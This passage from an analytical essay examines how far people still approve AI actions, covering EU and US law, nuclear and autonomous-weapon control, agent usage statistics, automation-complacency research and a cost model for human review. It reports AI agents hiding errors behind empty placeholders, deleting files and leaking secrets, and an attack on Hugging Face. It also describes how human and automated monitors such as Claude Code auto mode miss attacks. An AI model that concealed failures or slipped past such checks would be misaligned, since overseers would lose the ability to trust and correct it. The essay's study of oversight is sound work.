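Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, resist trusting its output too readily, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. For most systems this amounts to a human on the loop. The article generally demands more only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must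 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Legislators kept the human oversight requirement but gave companies longer to deploy systems without it, so for now Article 14 is better evidence of what European lawmakers want than of what people do.

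In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The governor had vetoed a bill with a similar purpose the year before. The ban supports the prediction that people will insist on a human decision when someone's livelihood is at stake. But it also suggests that some employers would otherwise leave the decision to AI, and the employees who want a person to decide usually don't choose the software. As with the GDPR, the ban's effect depends largely on whether a manager who approves a list of names without reading the files has made a decision.

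### Nuclear weapons

Wiener thought in 1960 that learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons. No government is known to have given an AI system that power, and it is the one people have most firmly refused to hand over.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same statement. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

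The statement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. Officers who must decide within minutes whether an attack is under way depend on sensors, communications and analysis, and AI can be used in all three. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes warnings from former military officials and other experts that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch. In that case a president would still give the order but, like Wiener's operator, would be acting on bad information.

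Governments have been much less willing to promise human control of the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of that system, including any AI in it, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

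A vote against a resolution doesn't show that a government plans to automate its arsenal. The United States also opposed a second UN resolution on military AI at the same session, so it may have objected to international rules on military AI more than to human control. But in February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

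Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject twice in 2026. In their accounts of the September meeting in Washington, China affirmed that AI must stay under human control, while the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification.

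The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

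If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise now covers all military decisions, not just those about nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or just being in the room. Bessent also said the agreement means that no major operation should be launched without a human. A general who orders an operation satisfies that rule even if software then picks every target. Similarly, the pension fund manager in Gensler's example approves a trading plan but never sees the orders. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

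Leaders have chosen to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves. No treaty requires them to, and a machine that fires on a signal would not be hard to build. They have also had little reason to give the decision up. But nobody outside these governments can inspect the arrangements, so the evidence that leaders have kept the decision is largely the governments' own assurances.

### Autonomous weapons

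Governments have been unwilling to promise that a person will approve each use of force with conventional weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how such weapons can be approved. The directive therefore does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often read it that way.

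Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems that defend bases or ships from sudden or massed attacks are exempt if a person supervises them. The human judgment can therefore come when officials approve the design or when a commander switches the weapon on, and need not come when the weapon fires. The department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about such weapons.

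Other countries have struggled to agree on stricter language. At UN talks in Geneva in 2025, governments spent much of their time discussing the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to SIPRI, and still had no agreed definition of the weapons. A few countries, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on covering only "lethal" ones. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, with 5 against and 8 abstaining (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The resolution asks negotiators to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, but it does not ban any weapons.

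Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together. Otherwise, he warns, each could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy.

A report from the war in Gaza shows why the definition matters. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972, quotes Israeli intelligence officers on an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. If the officers were right, a human was in the loop for every strike but contributed almost nothing, like the drone overseers whom Gwern described as becoming rubber stamps.

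The Straits Times reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran as a sign that AI now has a key role on the battlefield. Chen is an official of a rival power, and "AI-directed" does not specify whether people approved the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has settled in advance which decisions people must make.

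The United States is expanding its use of such weapons. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the military's AI and drones. Two Senate bills from June that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability have not passed. Official language on these weapons still favors human control, but governments have worded it so that they can give up much of it.

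### How much people delegate in ordinary use

Most AI agents do far duller work, and there the figures look more favorable to the predictions. In a February 2026 study of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 73% and judged 0.8% irreversible. It also found that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for approval. Most actions were low-risk, but agents' freedom varied widely. On scales from 1 to 10, routine checks of whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. But greater risk did not always mean less freedom. The riskiest group of actions that Anthropic lists, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic expects that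 many of these were security tests.

The 80% figure is probably too high, as are Anthropic's other estimates of human involvement. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test work and undo mistakes, so the low share of irreversible actions may reflect the type of work as much as anyone's caution. That share, 0.8% of the sample, is still about 8,000 actions. Many of them may have been harmless, since Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

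Large companies have been cautious too, though less so than a year earlier. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27%. Some of the other 60% may have held back because they expected no profit from agents, as the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey's figures don't cover how often the agents in use must ask for approval.

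Workers seem to want to hand over only part of their work to AI. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about the tasks in their jobs. The workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, and in 45% of the occupations they most often wanted an equal partnership with the machine. Claude Code's users similarly approve commands readily but reject 39% of plans. However, most of the workers surveyed had not yet spent months approving an AI system's actions, and their preferences can't predict what their employers will do.

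Anthropic believes models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which would make this restraint a choice. Narayanan suspects instead that people who deploy AI without much success know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't, which would make the restraint a response to unreliable products. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic sells the models and Narayanan is writing a book on his thesis.

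Anthropic's own staff are a small test case, because they know the models well and face few legal obstacles to using them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Part of that fall may only mean there was less to correct. But it is also what we would expect if much of people's reluctance to let the agent act alone came from its mistakes, and it suggests that this reluctance weakens as mistakes become rarer.

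## Why control was handed over in some cases and not in others

A drop in mistakes can only partly explain why people let AI systems act alone. Traders, programmers and AI laboratories stopped requiring human approval while their systems were still making expensive errors, and governments have kept humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons even though a very simple machine could do it.

| Case | What people were expected to do | What they handed over | What they kept | Who bears the cost of an error | What took the place of approval |
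|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Approve consequential orders | Single orders | Strategies and limits | The firm, its customers and other traders | Price, size and credit checks, automatic pauses |
| Coding agents | Approve each action | Most commands | Plans, much of the code review | The user, the employer and whoever uses the software | A second AI model, sandboxes |
| Unattended runs | Stay close enough to stop the agent | Hours of work at a time | Goals, the decision to use the results | The user and the owners of connected systems | Tests, reviewing agents, bans on particular commands |
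| AI laboratories | Not let AI build AI | Most coding, some research | Research priorities, releases | The laboratory and possibly everyone else | An automated monitor |
| Switching off | Stop a system that misbehaves | Some of the watching | Most decisions to stop | Often outsiders, such as Hugging Face | Automatic alerts |
| Medicine and employment | Decide for themselves | Some prescription renewals in Utah | New prescriptions and, in California, dismissals | Patients and employees | Mostly nothing |
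| Nuclear launch | Keep the decision | Possibly some of the analysis behind it | The decision itself | Everyone | Nothing |

In most of these cases, people handed over decisions that had to be made in large numbers and kept the occasional ones for themselves. The main exception is prescriptions, which American doctors sign in enormous numbers because the law requires it.

### Attention fades

Psychologists knew long before coding agents existed that people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case something went wrong. She cited research from 1950 showing that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people stop watching it effectively after about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their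 attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a developer can click "yes" on a command he hasn't read.

A plant can leave the monitoring to an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge thought checking the computer's individual decisions was even less realistic, and called it "an impossible task". A plant installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and he has no good basis for that either if the plant bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

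In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that people monitor an automated system too little when other work competes for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone did not prevent it. A developer who answers permission prompts in the middle of another task is working under these conditions.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the final checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the first kind of fault but often missed the second while feeling highly confident. They missed it because they ran general checks that could not have exposed it, or saw evidence of it and misread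 it.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until nobody can correct it, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Coding agents don't always fail obviously. In the Bun project, some hid errors behind empty placeholders.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) designed a new way of showing users the steps an agent had taken. With it, people spent less time finding errors and were more confident in their decisions, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

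Reviewers' fading attention explains why their approval stops protecting anyone, but not why people then abolish the approval step, since a bored reviewer can keep approving actions for years. It also doesn't explain who decides to abolish it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators refused to let a machine act on its own, much as the predictions said people would, but their employer overruled them.

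### Rivals who check less

Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues expected competition to weaken human checks, and trading fits their account best. A market maker who stops to approve each price loses money to one who doesn't.

The evidence from programming is weaker. Anthropic reports that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. The most productive engineers may have been the first to switch, in which case the setting accounts for less than that. A graduate student interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues worried that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". The student was talking about using AI at all, not about letting it act on its own, but also admitted not looking at much of what an agent does unless something isn't working.

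Companies act on how much faster they think AI makes them, which may differ from the real gain. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed older AI tools had sped them up, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the rivalry between nuclear powers is as serious as any, and they still leave the launch decision to people. A country may gain little by launching a few seconds sooner if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. In medicine, the law removes much of the advantage of checking less. California bars all health insurers from letting software alone refuse treatment, so none can legally get ahead that way. People also give up checks when they have no rivals, as Lee did while trying out Claude Code.

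### Machines that check machines

People may stop approving actions themselves once something else can do it for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two earlier ways to avoid constant approval prompts. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. Turning off all prompts takes no effort, but Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. Anthropic built auto mode to avoid both problems.

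This explanation doesn't fit individual programmers, because many had already turned off their prompts before auto mode arrived. Gusto adopted auto mode partly for that reason. The explanation fits organizations better. Vorwerck reports that Nuro had legal as well as security reasons for not letting engineers skip the prompts until it had an automated check. A company that may have to explain an accident usually wants a substitute for the prompts, even if a tired programmer can do without one.

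An organization can also test and improve an automated check, while nobody has found a similarly quick way to improve a bored human reviewer. When Apollo Research tried new attacks on a strengthened version of auto mode, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught.

Agents now do part of the supervision themselves. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* points out that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its user interrupts it. These questions bring a person back into the loop when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

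Where people have kept control of a decision, they usually have no automated check that could replace them. This doesn't show that they kept control because the check was missing. Perhaps nobody has built one for launching missiles or firing employees because the people in charge would not have used it.

### Reliability

People don't seem to have waited for AI systems to become reliable before handing over control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including by deleting them and leaking secrets, across 13 agent frameworks. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Use of agents still grew quickly. In surveys cited by Wu and colleagues, 31% of developers used them in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Narayanan's team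 measured only a slight improvement in reliability.

A user's own experience is a poor guide when harm is rare. After *n* actions without harm, a user can be 95% confident only that the chance of harm per action is below roughly

3/*n*

if all the actions are equally risky and independent of each other. To be that confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the user would have to see about 30,000 harmless actions, which takes 300 days at 100 a day. A new model would restart the count. People relax much sooner than that. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of Dissanayake's interviewees said.

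Greater reliability makes the remaining failures harder to catch. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

Reliability matters to people deciding whether to give AI systems more control. Most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents that finish their work reliably. But when asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, they asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their answers. An agent can meet those conditions and still make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are small, visible or reversible.

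Reliability therefore explains the least about why people gave up control in the cases where they already have. Fading attention explains why their approval had become such a weak check by then, and competition and impatience explain why many stopped giving it. Code and nuclear weapons also differ in how much harm a single human check might prevent, which none of these factors accounts for.

### When a look is worth its cost

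Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the size of the harm in dollars, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *k* the cost of looking. Reviewing the action pays only if

*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing every action, which comes to $0.28 each. These numbers are invented, but the catch rates in the table come from experiments.

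| Reviewer | Catch rate | A look pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Players of a game about spotting threats | about 67% | about $4,200 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | about $20,400 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about $55,600 |
| The same testers, counting only what auto mode missed | 0.57% | about $490,000 |

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on a game whose players knew they were looking for threats. Developers at work usually aren't looking for them, so they probably catch a smaller share than the players did. Some of the threats were ordinary commands that would run a file in which somebody had planted malicious code. A reviewer who sees only the command has little chance of catching those, however alert he is.

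The last row is based on the 6 commands in 1,053 that only the testers stopped. With auto mode running, the harm would have to be about 24 times as large as without it to justify paying a person to check as well. A company with an automated check like this therefore has little financial reason to keep human approval for every action.

Most commands can't do $20,400 worth of damage. If an agent ruins a file that has a saved copy, the user loses a few minutes. On these numbers, a developer can sensibly approve routine commands without reading them, but should still read one that could destroy a customer database.

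The result is very different for nuclear weapons. If a mistaken launch would kill a million people, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the total loss would be $10 trillion. Even if the chance of a mistake were one in a billion and a reviewer would catch only 5% of mistakes, a review would be worth $500, or five hours of the engineer's time. Leaders also face this decision so rarely that making it themselves takes almost none of their time.

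Review also causes delay, however, which can be harmful. Delay is the main reason market makers don't review their orders, and a government that expects to have only minutes to respond to an attack could be tempted to skip review too. Bainbridge considered failures that unfold within seconds and concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to them. If it can't have one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. The formula leaves out the option of not building the plant, because it assumes that the system will run and covers only whether somebody should watch it.

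People also don't always weigh the stakes as the formula recommends. Dissanayake's interviewees said they checked important work more carefully, and a survey of 448 Microsoft developers cited by Wu and colleagues found that they would accept less AI autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome. But when Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers actually grant, the answers varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. This may be partly because the kinds of work they asked about carry similar risks, but it also suggests that many people apply the same habit to all their work.

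#### When somebody else pays

The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the review would suffer the harm. If a company would bear only a tenth of the harm, then at the testers' average catch rate, review is worth its cost to the company only if the total harm exceeds about $204,000. For any harm between $20,400 and $204,000, review would be worth its cost to society as a whole, but the company saves money by skipping it. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, much of the harm fell on organizations that had no say in how closely anyone watched OpenAI's agents.

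Rules can close this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm or by requiring the review. Reputation can do the same on a smaller scale, which may be why Kai Zhou at Nuro checks Claude's work by hand when it affects other teams.

Bainbridge, whose paper explains why human monitors add so little, also predicted that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public "will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". That prediction has held for the decision to launch nuclear weapons but less well on the roads, where Waymo's passengers ride with nobody at the wheel.

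### What a failed prediction takes away

The safety argument that an AI system's goals hardly matter relied on these predictions, so it fails if people don't review the system's actions. The system may still be safe, because it may have no tendency to do damage or may be working in a sandbox where it can't do any.

To conclude that AI is dangerous, we would also need evidence that AI systems sometimes take seriously harmful actions and that other safeguards fail to stop them. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both claims. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code measures only users' behavior, so it doesn't support either claim.

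How much the failed prediction should lower someone's confidence that AI will be safe depends on how safe they expected it to be without human approval. For example, two people might both have thought there was a 90% chance that humans would keep approving AI's actions, and that AI would certainly be safe if they did. One thought AI would have a 50% chance of being safe without approval, and the other thought 94%. Before the prediction failed, the first was 95% confident that AI would be safe and the second more than 99%. Afterwards, they should be at 50% and 94%. They had seemed to agree because both expected humans to keep approving, so they had not needed to argue about how AI systems behave without approval.

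The failure also makes the kill switch more important. Without human approval, operators have to use the switch to stop every harmful action that the automated checks miss, and they are less likely to have seen what led up to those actions.

### A correction or an escape

Many people who might once have said that humans will approve each action now say that humans will set limits and review results. One can see this change as learning from experience or as a way to avoid ever being wrong.

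In the revised claim's favor, Lee and *AI as Normal Technology* both made it in 2025, before most of the evidence came in, so nobody invented it to rescue a failed forecast. It also describes real practice. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they controlled agents by restricting them in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing what they produced. Only some of this is reacting to what an agent has already done.

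The revised claim would be wrong if organizations regularly used results that nobody had reviewed, or let agents change their own limits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no person looked at about a third of the code changes, which is already some evidence against the claim.

The objection to this explanation is that "limits" and "review" can mean almost anything. A limit may be a list of forbidden commands or a general's order to begin an operation, and a review may mean reading every line or glancing at a test score. When people stop reading the code, they still choose the tests, and if agents write the tests, people still choose the agents. Humans can therefore be said to set the limits and review the results until no human gives any instructions.

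Lee's version is a correction because he said where he expected careful review to survive and where he didn't. Even if read as a forecast, Scott Bessent's statement that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions is closer to an escape, because he didn't say what being involved requires. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a decision and a date. For example, the forecast "In 2028, a person will read every change to the code that trains a leading AI model before anyone runs it" could easily turn out to be false.

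The revised claim corrects the original but supports a weaker conclusion. If people reject every harmful action, the harm never happens. Limits only restrict how far the harm spreads, and review finds it afterwards, if it leaves a visible sign. The participants who confidently missed silent faults were reviewing results. Anyone who accepts the revised claim therefore has to give up the idea that an AI system's goals hardly matter.

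### How the dispute is ending

In *Scientific Controversies* (1987), a collection of essays on disputes over matters such as nuclear power, the editors, Engelhardt and Caplan, distinguish five ways a controversy can close: loss of interest, force, consensus, sound argument and negotiation. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp points out in his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, that a controversy can end without anyone having found the truth.

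The dispute over whether people would approve each action seems to be ending mainly because people are losing interest in it. Bainbridge had given sound reasons in 1983 why a human monitor would fail, and Gwern had given sound reasons in 2016 why businesses would want to do without one. But programmers gave up approval because the prompts were tedious, and few of them were thinking of a debate about AI safety. Anthropic more or less made the choice for new Claude Code users by changing the default, though they can change the setting back.

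*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) cites Engelhardt's view that people usually expect facts and careful reasoning to settle scientific disputes and negotiation to settle political ones, with ethical disputes somewhere in between. Whether people *will* keep control of AI is a question of fact, but whether they *should* is partly political. Governments are negotiating over the second question for weapons but have not reached a consensus. The leaders of AI companies also disagree about whether to slow down.

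Vallverdú also quotes the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who said that a scientific controversy exists only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. The predictions about AI hardly qualify as one, because people made many of them in interviews, blog posts and jokes, where nobody is responsible for announcing that a claim has failed. Tyson changed his mind about unplugging AI, but President Trump was still repeating the old assurance in September 2026.
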